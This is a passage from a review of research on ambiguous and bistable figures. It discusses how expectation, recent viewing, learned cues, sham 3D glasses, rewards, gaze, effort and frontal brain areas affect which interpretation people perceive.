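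Another possible explanation is that some drawings require people to recognise an object, whereas the sphere only requires them to see which surface is in front. One drawing Rock's group used can be seen as a chef or a dog, but neither is easy to see unless the drawing is turned. In one experiment, uninformed people saw it first in a neutral position and later turned to favour one interpretation. Only 14% said they had seen the figure before. With a drawing like this, people may fail to report a reversal because they have never found the second object, and telling them what it is solves that problem.

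That can't be the whole explanation, because uninformed people failed to reverse some drawings that were ambiguous in depth, such as the hallway-pyramid figure and the drawing similar to the Necker cube. Horlitz and O'Leary describe an earlier experiment by Horlitz that hints at a smaller difference between kinds of figure. People looked at an unambiguous version of a figure and then saw the ambiguous one for a second. Those who knew about the alternatives were more likely than those who didn't to report the other version. This difference was significant for the figure-ground and object figures but not quite for the depth figure (p = 0.09).

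The task may matter as much as the stimulus. Someone who has identified a drawing as a vase has little reason to keep examining it. Zhang's participants, however, had to keep watching the direction of the front surface to do their task. Horlitz and O'Leary cite an experiment in which people took longer to see a first reversal, and then saw reversals less often, when a second task took up some of their attention. Knowing that a drawing is reversible may therefore help people see it reverse partly because it gives them a reason to keep attending to it, and Zhang's task gave the uninformed group a similar reason.

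No one seems to have varied the stimulus and the task separately. An experimenter could slowly tilt a Necker cube on a screen and ask people which quadrant its front face was in. If uninformed people saw frequent reversals, the task would be the likelier explanation for Zhang's result. If many saw none, the movement or the sphere itself would be the likelier explanation.

### How the three views explain the effect of knowledge

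Zhang's results favour the view that reversals come from competition and adaptation in the senses. People who did not suspect any ambiguity had frequent reversals, as that view predicts, and knowledge increased the rate only slightly. The results with drawings are harder to explain this way, because the competition model assumes two populations of neurons that are ready to compete. If someone has never seen the chef in the drawing, there may be no second population strong enough to take over. The model can then explain how the two percepts alternate once a person has seen both, but not how the person first finds the second one, which is where knowledge seems to help most for some drawings.

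An inference theorist can say that people who know about the other interpretation give it a higher prior probability. This fits the improvement Rock, Hall and Davis found when they described the alternatives. Zhang's result is harder to interpret. In the circular model of Leptourgos and colleagues, percepts reverse more often if the brain assumes that objects change more often. Zhang's informed participants had read that the animation always stayed the same, which should make reversals rarer, but also that their perception would fluctuate, which might make them more common. The theory does not specify which statement the visual system would use, so it could have explained a change in either direction.

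The results also partly fit the view that expectation affects only how people look and answer. Knowledge had a large effect when people had to find an object in a drawing, and a small one when they only had to see which surface was in front. This resembles Pylyshyn's distinction between recognition and early vision, and a greater readiness to report changes could explain the small effect. But knowledge also had a large effect on the still drawings that are ambiguous in depth, which Pylyshyn assigns to early vision. Pylyshyn would have to attribute that effect to attention. Lindauer's experiment does not rule this out, because it restricted eye movements but not shifts of attention.

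## Whether hints, recent experience and learned cues select the percept

To test whether expectation selects the percept, experimenters have to lead people to expect a particular interpretation, not just a change. They have used other pictures, the time of year, tones and sham 3D glasses. The resulting biases range from a few percentage points to almost total, and what people have just seen accounts for much of the largest ones.

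### Context and season

In 1935 the psychologist Robert Leeper showed people the ambiguous drawing of a young or old woman. Some had first seen a redrawn version that showed only one of the women, while others had only heard a description of her. Nearly everyone who had seen a redrawn version saw the same woman in the ambiguous drawing. The description had much less effect, although it should have created a similar expectation. So this standard example of perceptual set may mostly show priming by a picture with nearly the same lines.

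Jerome Bruner and Leigh Minturn avoided this problem in 1955 by showing their broken B after a series of other letters or a series of numbers, none of which had its shape. They also asked people to draw what they had seen, and people tended to close the gap after letters and leave it open after numbers. The drawings are slightly better evidence than the names people gave, but people drew from memory, and someone who has decided that a shape was a B will probably draw a B.

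In 1961 Bugelski and Alampay showed people the rat-man, a drawing that looks like either a rat or a bald man with glasses. People who had first looked at drawings of other animals were more likely to see the rat. A general readiness to see animals seems to have been enough, though it may have worked by bringing the names of animals to mind.

Brugger and Brugger (1993) showed the duck-rabbit to 265 people on Easter Sunday and to 276 others on a Sunday in October. More people saw a rabbit at Easter, a statistically significant difference, while most people in October saw a bird. The samples were large, but the researchers did not assign people to a season, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

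These classic experiments mostly tested what people saw or named first. Biases tend to be largest when a stimulus first appears, so the results are a poor guide to whether context also makes a percept last longer.

Context can also appear alongside the ambiguous figure. Ouhnana, Jennings and Kingdom (2017), in *Common contextual influences in ambiguous and rivalrous figures*, placed an unambiguous rotating cube above or below a rotating Necker cube for 30 seconds at a time. The unambiguous cube sometimes changed direction, and five observers, two of them authors, reported whether the two cubes were turning the same way or opposite ways. The researchers measured how closely the perceived direction of the Necker cube followed that of its neighbour. They repeated the experiment with binocular rivalry, in which the two eyes saw cubes turning in different directions. Observers whose perception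 followed the neighbouring cube more closely in one experiment tended to show the same pattern in the other, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.99.

The correlations suggest that context affects both kinds of stimulus in a similar way, but they could also reflect a response bias. The researchers inferred the perceived direction from the answers "same" and "opposite", so someone who pressed "same" whenever they were unsure would appear to be strongly influenced by context with both stimuli.

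### Why a glimpse and a long look have opposite effects

Ouhnana and colleagues also describe work by Long and colleagues, who showed people an unambiguous version of a figure and then the ambiguous one. People tended to see the ambiguous figure the same way after a brief look at the unambiguous version, but the other way after a long look.

The usual explanation is that looking at a picture leaves two traces, priming and adaptation. Priming builds up quickly and then levels off, while adaptation keeps growing as long as the neurons stay active. Priming is therefore stronger after a glimpse, and adaptation overtakes it during a long look.

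Some invented numbers make this easier to follow. Suppose that priming grows towards 0.2 with a time constant of half a second, and that adaptation grows towards 0.5 with a time constant of 20 seconds. After t seconds of looking, the net bias towards the same percept is

bias = 0.2 × (1 − e^(−t/0.5)) − 0.5 × (1 − e^(−t/20))

The last column of the table gives the bias for a second person, whose adaptation has a time constant of 5 seconds instead of 20.

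| Time spent looking | Priming | Adaptation | Net bias | Net bias for a person who adapts faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.17 | 0.02 | +0.15 | +0.08 |
| 5 seconds | 0.20 | 0.11 | +0.09 | −0.12 |
| 60 seconds | 0.20 | 0.48 | −0.28 | −0.30 |

The bias changes sign after about 10 seconds for the first person and about 2.5 seconds for the second, so a five-second look would prime the first and adapt the second.

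Something like this may explain a result in Mozhdehfarahbakhsh, Hecker and colleagues (2024), *Visual imagination can influence visual perception*. They showed 21 people an unambiguous cube for five seconds, then a blank screen for 0.3 seconds, then a Necker cube. On average, the first cube made no difference to how people saw the Necker cube. But some people usually saw it the same way as the first cube, and others usually saw it the opposite way. The results were mixed in the same way for a figure that could be seen as an 8 or an S.

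These individual differences were probably not just noise, because they also appeared when people only imagined the unambiguous figure for five seconds. People primed by the real picture tended to be primed by the imagined one too, with correlations of about 0.5 for both kinds of figure. Imagining a cube may activate some of the same neurons as seeing one. However, a text cue named the figure before each picture and each attempt to imagine it, so participants who habitually answered "same" or "different" after such a cue would produce the same correlation without any neural trace.

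The rule about exposure is about how long a single picture stays in view, not how long ago people saw it. The binocular rivalry experiment, in which recent and longer-term exposure had opposite effects, was about how the effects of many pictures accumulate, so the rule doesn't contradict it.

The kind of picture matters as well. Liaci, Fischer and colleagues (2018), in *Positive and negative hysteresis effects*, made nine cube patterns that changed gradually from clearly facing one way to clearly facing the other, with the fully ambiguous pattern fifth. They made a similar series of nine Mona Lisas by changing the curve of her mouth from sad to happy. People saw each series forwards, backwards and in random order.

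If recent pictures had no effect, the percept should change at the same point in the series whichever way it runs. Priming should delay the change, for example to the sixth picture going forwards and the fourth going backwards. Adaptation should make the change come early, while the picture still slightly favours the old interpretation. The researchers found priming for the cubes and adaptation for the Mona Lisas. The two effects were about the same size and accounted for up to 34% of the variation in percepts that the procedure produced. The same procedure can push people towards what they have just seen in one kind of picture and away from it in another, which a rule based only on viewing time would not predict.

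When the pictures appear in random order, the effects of earlier pictures should average out, so the percept should change halfway between the points where it changes in the forward and backward series. This happened for the Mona Lisas. For the cubes, the random results matched those of one ordered series. Liaci and colleagues attribute this to the lifelong preference for seeing cubes from above. They assume that memory can override only a limited amount of evidence in the picture, and that this preference alone nearly reaches that limit in one direction. This is plausible, but they needed the extra assumption to fit the result.

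### Recent percepts compared with a learned tone

These experiments used different figures and different people, so their effects are hard to compare. Schmack and colleagues measured three influences at once in their task with tones and dot spheres. For each ambiguous sphere, they noted whether its perceived rotation matched that of the unambiguous sphere just before it, that of the previous ambiguous sphere, and the direction the tone currently predicted. Each of their two experiments had 31 participants.

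Each reported effect is the percentage of matching trials minus the percentage of non-matching trials. An effect of 28.7 points, for example, means that about 64% of trials matched and 36% did not.

| Influence | Difference in experiment 1 | Matching trials | Difference in experiment 2 | Matching trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unambiguous sphere just before | 28.7 points | 64% | 39.6 points | 70% |
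| Previous ambiguous sphere | 45.1 points | 73% | 28.2 points | 64% |
| Direction predicted by the tone | 5.4 points | 53% | 6.2 points | 53% |

The unambiguous sphere's priming effect fits the rule about exposure, because each sphere stayed on the screen only until the participant responded, usually in less than a second.

The effect of the previous ambiguous sphere is harder to interpret, because successive percepts can match without any memory of the last one. Suppose someone sees ambiguous spheres turn left 80% of the time, whatever came before. Two successive ambiguous spheres will then match 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) and differ 32% of the time, a gap of 36 points. Strong preferences occur in this task, as the three excluded volunteers showed, so some of the apparent memory is probably a stable bias. The effect of the unambiguous sphere does not have this problem, because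 the experimenters chose which way that sphere turned.

The tone had a much smaller effect. Each participant in the first experiment saw 72 ambiguous spheres, so a 53% match is about two more matches than expected by chance. But the effect was statistically reliable in both experiments, including the second, in which participants could not prepare the final key press.

To check whether the tone had only swayed answers that participants were unsure of, the researchers looked at just the ambiguous trials rated "very sure". These were more than 75% of the total in the first experiment and more than 55% in the second. The tone still had an effect, of 6.9 points in the first experiment and 17.1 points in the second. The second figure may be too high, because in that experiment how often people said they were very sure also depended on whether the percept agreed with the tone. Selecting the confident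 trials may therefore have selected trials on which the two agreed.

Participants had learned what the tones predicted. In the first experiment, they responded to unambiguous spheres in 613 milliseconds when the tone had predicted the right direction and in 642 when it had not. Those who gained more speed from the tone also showed a larger bias on ambiguous trials (a correlation of 0.42). In the second experiment, the correlation was 0.32 and not quite significant.

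Schmack and colleagues also compared eight Bayesian models, one for each combination of the three influences. The model that included all three as priors and added them together did best in both experiments. This supports a separate effect of the tone, but the models had no separate term for a bias in judgement, so the comparison cannot show that the tone changed what people saw.

### Cue recruitment

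In Pavlov's experiments, a dog that had often heard a signal before getting food began to salivate at the signal. Cue recruitment applies this kind of conditioning to visual perception. The visual system already relies on certain signals to work out depth, such as the small differences between the two eyes' images. Researchers call these trusted cues. The experimenter pairs a trusted cue, in place of the food, with a new signal that has no natural connection to depth, in place of the sound. If the new signal later changes what people see when the trusted cue is absent, the visual system has recruited it.

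After Pavlov, many psychologists expected vision to be trainable in this way, but according to the vision scientist Backus, experiments did not confirm the prediction. In 2006, Haijiang, Backus and colleagues succeeded in a direct test using a rotating Necker cube. During training, trusted cues forced people to see the cube turn in a particular direction, and it drifted up the screen when it turned one way and down when it turned the other. The experimenters then removed the trusted cues but kept the drift. People tended to see the cube turn in the direction that had gone with that drift during training.

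Researchers have since trained people with many other signals, including the cube's location, its surface texture, the colour of the light and the person's own movements. *Cue-Recruitment for Extrinsic Signals after Training with Low Information Stimuli* notes that location and drift usually produce more learning than the object's shape, so the visual system seems readier to learn some connections than others.

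Signals that are not part of the object are the hardest to train. In *Absence of Cue-Recruitment for Extrinsic Signals*, sounds, spots and swirling dots had no effect on the perceived rotation after training. The later experiments with low-information stimuli used weaker trusted cues, which left more for the new signal to contribute. In those, a ring of moving dots around the cube had a weak effect, but a sound still had none. However, Ouhnana and colleagues list a sound among the cues that worked in 2006, which is hard to reconcile with these failures.

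Yet tones did influence how people saw the dot spheres of Schmack and colleagues, and in another experiment tones outweighed a visual cue. In *Cross-modal auditory priors drive the perception of bistable visual stimuli* (2021), Pálffy, Farkas and colleagues showed 29 people a vertical pair of dots that then became horizontal. On most trials a brief streak of motion showed whether the pair had turned clockwise or anticlockwise. On 30% of trials there was no streak, so the pair could have turned either way.

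A high or low tone, together with a yellow disc that moved up or down, preceded each pair. On unambiguous trials, the tone and the disc always predicted the same direction, and the prediction was right 86% of the time. The direction each combination predicted could change every 40 trials. On half of the ambiguous trials, the tone predicted one direction and the disc the other.

When the two cues agreed, people tended to report the direction the cues predicted. When the cues conflicted, people followed the tone more often than the disc. Pálffy and colleagues had expected this because sounds should become more useful when vision is uncertain. But the study used only one kind of sound and one kind of disc, so the tones may simply have been easier to notice or remember. The researchers describe all their effects as subtle.

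The participants repeated the task a week later, and those who had relied most on the tone the first time tended to do so again. But without two people with extreme scores, the correlation between the two sessions was 0.18 and no longer significant. Participants always pressed the right arrow for clockwise and the left for anticlockwise, so a tone could have prepared them to press a particular key, as in the first experiment by Schmack and colleagues.

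Tones may have worked here but not in the cue-recruitment experiments for at least two reasons. Both groups of researchers who found an effect had told participants that the cues were related to the direction of motion. The participants could therefore have used the tones deliberately, to guide attention or to settle a doubtful answer, without the visual system having recruited them as a cue. Alternatively, the effect could be real but too small for many experiments to detect. Given the variation among the first 31 participants in the dot-sphere task, an experiment with only eight people would have had a standard error of about 3.3 points, so a bias of 5.4 points would not have been statistically significant.

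### The placebo glasses

Cue-recruitment experiments do not require people to believe anything about the new signal. Sterzer, Schmack and several colleagues instead tried to create an explicit belief. In *Believing is seeing*, Sterzer, Frith and Petrovic (2008) borrowed the method from pain research, in which people receive a sham treatment and the experimenter secretly reduces the painful stimulus so that the treatment seems to work. The sham treatment still makes the stimulus feel less painful in a later test without the secret reduction.

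Schmack, Rössler and colleagues (2015), in *Linking unfounded beliefs to genetic dopamine availability*, describe in detail how they applied this to an ambiguous rotating sphere, with 102 participants:

1. The experimenters said that the study was about depth perception and that participants would sometimes wear 3D glasses. Filters in the glasses would supposedly make the sphere turn mostly in one direction, and turning the glasses round would reverse the effect. In fact the glasses were completely transparent.
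2. Participants watched the ambiguous sphere without the glasses for three runs of four minutes each and pressed keys to report its direction. This gave a baseline.
3. In two training runs, participants wore the glasses. The experimenters secretly added depth cues that made the sphere turn in the promised direction about 80% of the time. The sphere changed direction about as often as each person's percept had reversed in the baseline runs, to make the changes seem spontaneous. Between the runs the experimenters turned the glasses round, and the favoured direction changed too.
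4. In the test runs, participants wore the glasses again, but the extra depth cues were gone and the sphere was ambiguous.
5. Two more baseline runs without the glasses followed.

The trick seems to have worked. Afterwards, 80 of the 102 participants said they had noticed no difference between the two kinds of sphere. Of the 22 who had noticed one, 16 attributed it to something like tiredness or getting used to the task.

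The researchers divided the length of each person's phases by that person's average at baseline. During training, phases in the expected direction were longer than the others by 1.52 times the baseline average, because the sphere really was turning that way. In the test, the difference was 0.14 times the baseline average. For someone whose phases normally last 10 seconds, that could mean 10.7 seconds for the expected direction and 9.3 for the other, so the person would see the expected direction about 53.5% of the time.

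Sterzer and colleagues called the effect in the original experiment "dramatic". In these later data, the effect was statistically clear but less than a tenth the size of the difference during training, and about as large as the effect of the learned tones.

### Belief or training

The design deals fairly well with the obvious rival explanation, that participants simply went on seeing what they had been seeing. Everyone trained with both directions, and the bias in the test followed the way the glasses were facing. The researchers also balanced the order of the runs, so that the last training run could not favour one direction across the whole group. Looking for four minutes at a sphere that turns mostly one way should also cause adaptation, which would favour the opposite direction. The bias was about as strong in the second test run as in the first, whereas an after-effect of training should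 have faded.

It is also possible that the glasses became a conditioned cue. Their orientation went with a direction of rotation throughout training, just as upward or downward drift did with the Necker cube. The visual system could have learned this connection even if the participant had believed nothing about filters. The failures with sounds and spots make this less likely, because the glasses' orientation has even less to do with the sphere than a ring of dots around it would. But nobody seems to have tested glasses on their own as a cue.

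All 102 participants both heard the story and had the biased training, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of belief and learning. That would take at least two more groups. One would hear the story about the filters but see an ordinary ambiguous sphere during the training runs, so any effect would have to come from belief. The other would have the biased training while wearing the glasses but be told that the glasses were plain and only there for comfort, so any effect would have to come from learning.

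Even this comparison would be imperfect, because people who are told that the glasses work may stop believing it when they put them on and notice no difference. The placebo design includes training partly to make the story convincing.

Other experiments suggest that a statement can have some effect without any training. In the Necker cube experiment by Leptourgos and colleagues, a false statement about what most people see changed answers more than the glasses did, though the two measures are not directly comparable. Leeper's descriptions, however, had little effect compared with his pictures. In all these cases, people knew which answer the experimenter's statement favoured.

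### Delusion-proneness and connections in the brain

Schmack and colleagues were interested in the glasses mainly for what they might reveal about delusions, which are false beliefs that people hold onto despite the evidence. If strong beliefs can change what people see, the world may seem to confirm those beliefs. People prone to delusions should then be more susceptible to the glasses.

Schmack, Gòmez-Carrillo de Castro and colleagues (2013), in *Delusions and the role of beliefs in perceptual inference*, tested this in healthy people, who answered a questionnaire about suspicions, special powers and the paranormal. People with more delusion-like ideas perceived the ambiguous stimulus less stably, but the glasses biased their perception more. The researchers suggest that unstable perception may help delusions form, while a strong influence of belief on perception may help them last.

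They also used the glasses with a separate group of people in a brain scanner. Expectation affected activity in the visual cortex and was accompanied by stronger responses in the orbitofrontal cortex, an area behind the eyes that seemed to encode the belief. In people with more delusion-like ideas, activity in the orbitofrontal cortex was more closely correlated with that in the part of the visual cortex that responds to motion. We would expect this if the frontal area were sending the belief to the visual area. But the correlation does not show which area influences the other, and attention to one direction of motion could also produce it.

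The 2015 study also examined a gene that affects how quickly the brain breaks down dopamine, a chemical messenger that researchers have long linked to psychosis. People whose version of the gene should leave more dopamine available held delusion-like beliefs more firmly, and the glasses biased them more. The study does not independently confirm the link between delusion-like beliefs and the glasses' effect, because all but one of its 102 participants had already been in the 2013 study. The genetic result comes from a single gene and a modest sample, and the researchers say it needs replication.

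*Enhanced predictive signalling in schizophrenia* (Schmack, Rothkirch and colleagues, 2017) compared 21 people with schizophrenia and 28 healthy people. The induced belief affected the patients' percepts less overall, the opposite of what a simple extension of the earlier results would predict. Among the patients, though, those with more severe delusions and hallucinations were more affected. The link between the orbitofrontal cortex and the visual motion area was also stronger in the patients than in the healthy group.

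If the belief affects vision through that link, a stronger link should have produced a larger effect. The researchers suggest that patients are slower to adopt beliefs from other people, and that the brain compensates by giving the beliefs they do have more influence on perception. This could be right, but the researchers made the explanation to fit both results. To test it, experimenters could ask patients how firmly they believe in the glasses and compare those who believe equally firmly.

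Several other studies, including *Enhanced predictive signalling in schizophrenia*, have had mixed results. *Models of persecutory delusions* cites another in which expectations from the experiment influenced delusion-prone people less than others when the task was perceptual, but not when it was cognitive. The finding of unstable perception has had better support. In *Faster bi-stable visual switching in psychosis*, people with psychosis saw an ambiguous rotating cylinder reverse more often than healthy people did, and the patients' close relatives showed a similar pattern. The groups did not differ in how many changes they reported when the cylinder really changed direction, so the patients were probably not just readier to report a change.

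## Whether expectation changes the percept, the gaze or the report

The biases that tones, pictures and sham glasses produce could come from changes in what people perceive, where they look or how they answer. To tell these apart, experimenters have recorded eye movements, controlled gaze and looked for signs of the percept that do not depend on a report. The most thorough recent attempt examined motivation rather than expectation, but much of its method suits both.

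### Rewards, answers and eye movements

In 2006 Balcetis and Dunning told people that they would get a pleasant or an unpleasant food after the experiment, depending on whether a picture showed a farm animal or a sea creature. The picture can be seen as either a donkey or a seal, and most people reported the animal that went with the pleasant food. Psychologists disagree about whether these people saw what they wanted to see or only said so. *Motivation biases behavior but not perception* (Wolf, Lappe and Riddell, 2026) reports four experiments on this question.

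One study measured how rewards affected judgements of speed. Twenty people followed two moving dots with their eyes, one after the other, and chose the faster. One dot always moved at 8 degrees of visual angle per second and the other at one of nine speeds between 4 and 12. Later in the experiment, half of the participants earned 10 cents for correctly choosing the first dot and 1 cent for correctly choosing the second. The other half had the opposite rates.

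People's eyes tend to follow the motion they perceive rather than the motion on the retina. Before the rewards began, eye speed and judgements agreed closely (a correlation of 0.95). So if a reward made a dot look faster, the eyes should have followed it faster. On a scale where 0 means no bias, the rewards biased the answers by 1.75 on average and the eye movements by only 0.04. Wolf and colleagues concluded that the rewards had changed people's answers but not the speeds they saw.

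The two biases differed reliably, so at least part of the effect was on answers alone. But the eye-movement bias varied widely among the 20 participants, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.9 to 1.0. An effect on perceived speed half as large as the effect on answers would still fit these data. The dots were hard to compare but not multistable, so this experiment did not test which of two percepts people see.

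Rewards also changed where people looked. In another experiment, 60 people searched for digits hidden in visual noise on two discs, one above the other. Finding a digit earned points equal to its value, and one disc mostly contained high digits. On average, people looked 0.3 degrees from the midpoint between the discs, towards the more valuable one. The closer they looked to a disc, the better they detected its digits. Detection was slightly but not significantly better on the valuable disc, and no difference remained once the researchers had allowed for gaze.

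### Gaze on the duck-rabbit and similar figures

Wolf and colleagues suspected that gaze could explain the earlier results with ambiguous pictures. They showed 16 people the duck-rabbit, the seal-donkey, the young or old woman, Bruner's broken B and 30 blends of a face and a house. People looked freely and pressed buttons to report what they saw. Their gaze began to differ between the two percepts about 0.27 seconds before the button press for the duck-rabbit, 0.36 seconds before it for the young or old woman and 0.07 seconds before it for the broken B.

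This timing is weaker evidence than it seems. People usually need a few hundred milliseconds to notice a change and press a button, so the percept may have changed before the gaze did. Someone who has just started to see a rabbit may well look at the rabbit's face.

The researchers then asked the same people to try to see a particular interpretation, without mentioning eye movements. People looked at different places depending on which interpretation they were trying to see. These places were 4.6 degrees apart on the duck-rabbit, 6.2 degrees apart on the seal-donkey, and about 2.5 degrees apart on the other two drawings.

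To test whether gaze could cause the percept, Wolf and colleagues had 24 other people look at one of two spots on each picture. The picture disappeared after 0.3 seconds, or sooner if their gaze moved more than 1.5 degrees. People tended to report the percept associated with the spot they were looking at. The effect was clear for the broken B and the young or old woman, weaker for the duck-rabbit (p = 0.036) and not significant for the seal-donkey (p = 0.107), the figure used in the original study of motivation. In the blends, the face looked as strong as the house when it made up 43% of the image if people looked between its eyes, and 49% if they looked at a feature of the house.

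Where people look can influence what they report seeing when they glimpse an ambiguous picture. The experiments did not test longer viewing, and they relied on ordinary reports, which could reflect the same kind of response bias that appeared in the judgements of speed. Nobody who looked at the ambiguous pictures earned a reward for either interpretation, so the researchers showed that rewards can shift gaze and that gaze can bias the percept, but not that a reward changes an ambiguous percept by shifting gaze.

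### Wanting a percept and expecting it

None of the four experiments changed how likely people thought a particular percept was. This matters on the inference view because a reward changes how much an answer is worth, but not how probable an interpretation is. An ideal observer would use the prior to work out what is there and consider the reward only when choosing an answer. An inference theorist could therefore predict that rewards would not affect the eye movements but that a learned prediction would. Wolf and colleagues mention that models with a built-in assumption of slow motion fit both perceived speed and eye movements, so at least one lifelong expectation may influence both.

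The results on gaze carry over better to expectation. If looking at the duck's bill favours the duck, it should do so whether the person looks there out of hope, on instruction or because they expect a duck. The experiment on speed is also a reason for caution about small effects, such as those of the learned tones and the placebo glasses, because it shows that answers can shift a good deal while another measure of perception hardly changes.

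The evidence is mixed even for motivation. Marx and Einhäuser, whom Wolf and colleagues cite, concluded in 2015 that reward does affect perception in binocular rivalry.

### Holding a percept at will

Experiments on voluntary control show how much a person's state of mind can influence what they perceive. In 2004 Meng and Tong found that people could prolong their chosen view of the Necker cube, but were much less able to keep a house or a face in view during binocular rivalry.

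van Ee, van Dam and Brouwer (2005), in *Voluntary control and the dynamics of perceptual bi-stability*, provide figures for a similar comparison. Six observers looked at each stimulus normally, tried to hold one percept, tried to hold the other, or tried to speed up reversals. Besides the cube and two kinds of rivalry, the researchers used a slanted surface whose perspective and binocular depth cues indicated opposite slants. The table gives the share of time for which observers saw one of the two percepts.

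| Percept | Normal viewing | Trying to hold it | Trying to hold the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slant given by binocular depth | 51% | 72% | 31% |
| Necker cube from below | 46% | 64% | 26% |
| House, in rivalry with a face | 51% | 63% | 38% |
| Left-tilted grating, in rivalry with a right-tilted one | 50% | 57% | 42% |

Effort could therefore move the share by 38 points for the cube but only 15 for the gratings. Even with the cube, observers saw the unwanted view about a quarter to a third of the time. Trying to speed up reversals made each view of the cube about a third shorter but left the share at 46%.

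Observers also differed greatly. One made the view from above last 11.5 seconds on average instead of 3.3, while another made it last 2.7 instead of 2.1. All six practised for many hours and worked with the gratings before the cube, so practice might have helped them control the cube. Practice can't be the main explanation, though, because they had as much control over the slanted surface, which came first.

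Gaze is unlikely to explain these results, because the figures were only 1.2 degrees wide and observers had to keep their eyes within a central area about half that size. Gaze could have mattered far more with the duck-rabbit that Wolf and colleagues used, which was more than 19 degrees wide. Observers viewing the slanted surface are also unlikely to have simply pressed the requested key, because they almost always reported the slant correctly during stretches when the depth cues agreed and made it unambiguous.

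Attention within the small figures remains a possible explanation. Chong, Tadin and Blake (2005) suspect that studies disagree about control over rivalry partly because they did not systematically control attention. They found that attending to an image in rivalry can prolong its dominance, so rivalry and the cube may differ only in degree.

Brain recordings suggest that effort affects fairly early processing. Pitts and colleagues (2008) asked people to reverse a figure as often as possible, to keep it stable or to watch passively. Trying to reverse it strengthened an electrical response that is linked to reversals and occurs about 150 milliseconds after the figure appears. Klink, van Ee and colleagues (2008) likewise argue that voluntary control interacts with adaptation before the brain has settled on a percept. If that is right, effort changes more than what people report, but an early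 effect could still come from attention.

### Surroundings and the results of one's own actions

Context can influence what people see without any effort on their part to see it. In *Interaction of bottom-up and top-down processes in the perception of ambiguous figures*, Intaitė, Noreika and colleagues (2013) tested whether the effects of context and adaptation add together. They showed 62 participants a drawing of overlapping squares that reverses like a Necker cube. Before some trials, participants stared for two minutes at an unambiguous version of the drawing. On some trials, four unambiguous versions surrounded the ambiguous one.

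After adaptation alone, people first saw the opposite orientation on 60% of trials, 10 points above chance. With the surrounding copies alone, their first percept matched the copies on 80% of trials, 30 points above chance. When both influences favoured the same percept, people saw it first on 91% of trials, close to the 90% expected if the two effects add. When the influences opposed each other, the first percept matched the copies on 70% of trials, as expected (50 + 30 − 10).

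Intaitė and colleagues concluded that context and adaptation work through independent mechanisms. Their effects were close to additive, but two inputs to the same population of neurons could also add up. Multiplying the odds, as Bayes' rule does, predicts 86% and 73%, which are also close to the results. It is also unclear whether the copies created an expectation, since neighbouring shapes may influence each other within the visual system. The researchers asked people to look at a central point, so large shifts of gaze probably don't explain the results.

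An expectation can also come from a person's own action. Dogge, Gayet and colleagues (2018) had people turn a knob that seemed to rotate an image on a screen, in *The influence of action-effect anticipation on bistable perception*. On most trials, the image was unambiguous and matched the turn. Occasionally it was ambiguous, and the researchers recorded whether people saw the version that matched the turn.

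In two binocular rivalry experiments, the eyes received gratings tilted in opposite directions. First percepts matched the turn 51% of the time in one experiment (22 people) and 46% in the other (20 people), showing no sign of the predicted effect. With an ambiguous dot sphere, 59% of percepts matched the turn, and each of the 19 participants saw the matching direction more than half of the time. Voluntary control is also weaker in rivalry.

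The sphere began to move only after the turn had ended, so sensations from the moving hand were less likely to influence the percept. People answered by choosing between pictures of the two rotations with the up and down arrow keys, so that a leftward turn would not prepare a leftward key press. But someone who was unsure could still have chosen the picture that matched the turn. The rivalry experiment with 20 people used a similar answer method and found no such tendency. This is some evidence against a response bias, although people may have been less sure about the sphere than about the gratings.

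The other rivalry experiment had the strictest control, since people named the colour of the grating they saw and the researchers worked out its tilt from the colour. It would be useful to repeat the sphere experiment with a question of this kind and without the red dot. The dot marked the side towards which people had to turn the front of the sphere, and may have drawn their attention there.

### Signs of the percept without a report

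Pupil size can sometimes indicate what a person sees, because the pupil tends to be smaller while the brighter of two rival images is dominant. The pupil also often widens after a reversal, but this does not show which percept has become dominant. In their experiment with the sphere made of triangles, Zhang, Marshev and Brascamp found that the pupil widened after reversals when people had to report them, but not when people reported the orientation of the triangles instead. The widening therefore seems to reflect the reversal's importance to the task.

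Reporting can change brain activity too. *The No-Report Paradigm* describes a 2014 experiment in which Frässle and colleagues showed people's two eyes patterns that drifted in opposite directions. The eyes reflexively follow the dominant pattern, so the researchers used eye movements to identify it and compared brain activity with and without reports. When people reported their percepts, frontal areas were more active during rivalry than during a replay of the same changes. Without reports, the frontal difference disappeared, but differences in visual and parietal areas remained.

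Much of the frontal activity in earlier studies may therefore have come from monitoring and reporting the percept. But a brain scan can miss activity that is brief or involves few neurons. *Feedback information transfer in the human brain reflects bistable perception* (2023) used electrical recordings from the scalp and identified percepts from eye movements. Signals passing from the front of the brain towards the back were related to the percept even when people made no report. This finding is compatible with frontal influence on the percept, but it is a correlation and cannot show that the signals cause the percept.

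### Do frontal and parietal areas cause reversals?

Leopold and Logothetis's suggestion that reversals start in frontal and parietal areas relied partly on comparisons between rivalry and replay. *The role of frontal and parietal brain areas in bistable perception* (2011) identified a flaw in these comparisons. Real changes of percept often pass through a mixture of the two images, but the replays usually showed sudden changes. Frontal and parietal areas were more active when a change lasted longer, and when the replay copied the real durations, it produced as much activity as rivalry did. At least some of the activity seems to be a response to the change. The matter was still controversial when Brascamp, Sterzer and colleagues reviewed the research in *Multistable Perception and the Role of the Frontoparietal Cortex in Perceptual Inference* (2018).

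A more direct test is to disturb a brain area with magnetic pulses through the skull and see whether reversals change. De Graaf and colleagues (2011) did this while people watched an ambiguous moving figure. Pulses over the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer side of the frontal lobe, interfered with people's voluntary control over reversals. The pulses had no detectable effect when people watched passively.

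Later work also found effects on spontaneous reversals. In *An active role of inferior frontal cortex in conscious experience* (2021), Weilnhammer, Fritsch and colleagues propose that a visual motion area detects the conflict in an ambiguous stimulus and passes it to the inferior frontal cortex, which sends back signals that help resolve it. Disturbing this frontal area made reversals less frequent, as the proposal predicts. In *Causal roles of prefrontal cortex during spontaneous perceptual switching*, also from 2021, pulses over three frontal areas changed when reversals occurred, but only if the experimenters timed the pulses to particular patterns of activity across the brain. Earlier experiments delivered pulses without regard to these patterns, which might explain why they found no effect.

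The evidence on parietal areas is less consistent. *Parietal theta burst TMS does not modulate bistable perception* reports that rapid bursts of pulses had no effect, although the same group had previously slowed reversals with two pulses a second. The paper also mentions monkey recordings in which frontal activity changed before the percept did.

It now seems likely that frontal cortex can influence reversals, so its activity probably does not merely follow them. But if disturbing an area slows reversals, they may still normally start elsewhere, because input from any connected area could alter how long percepts last.

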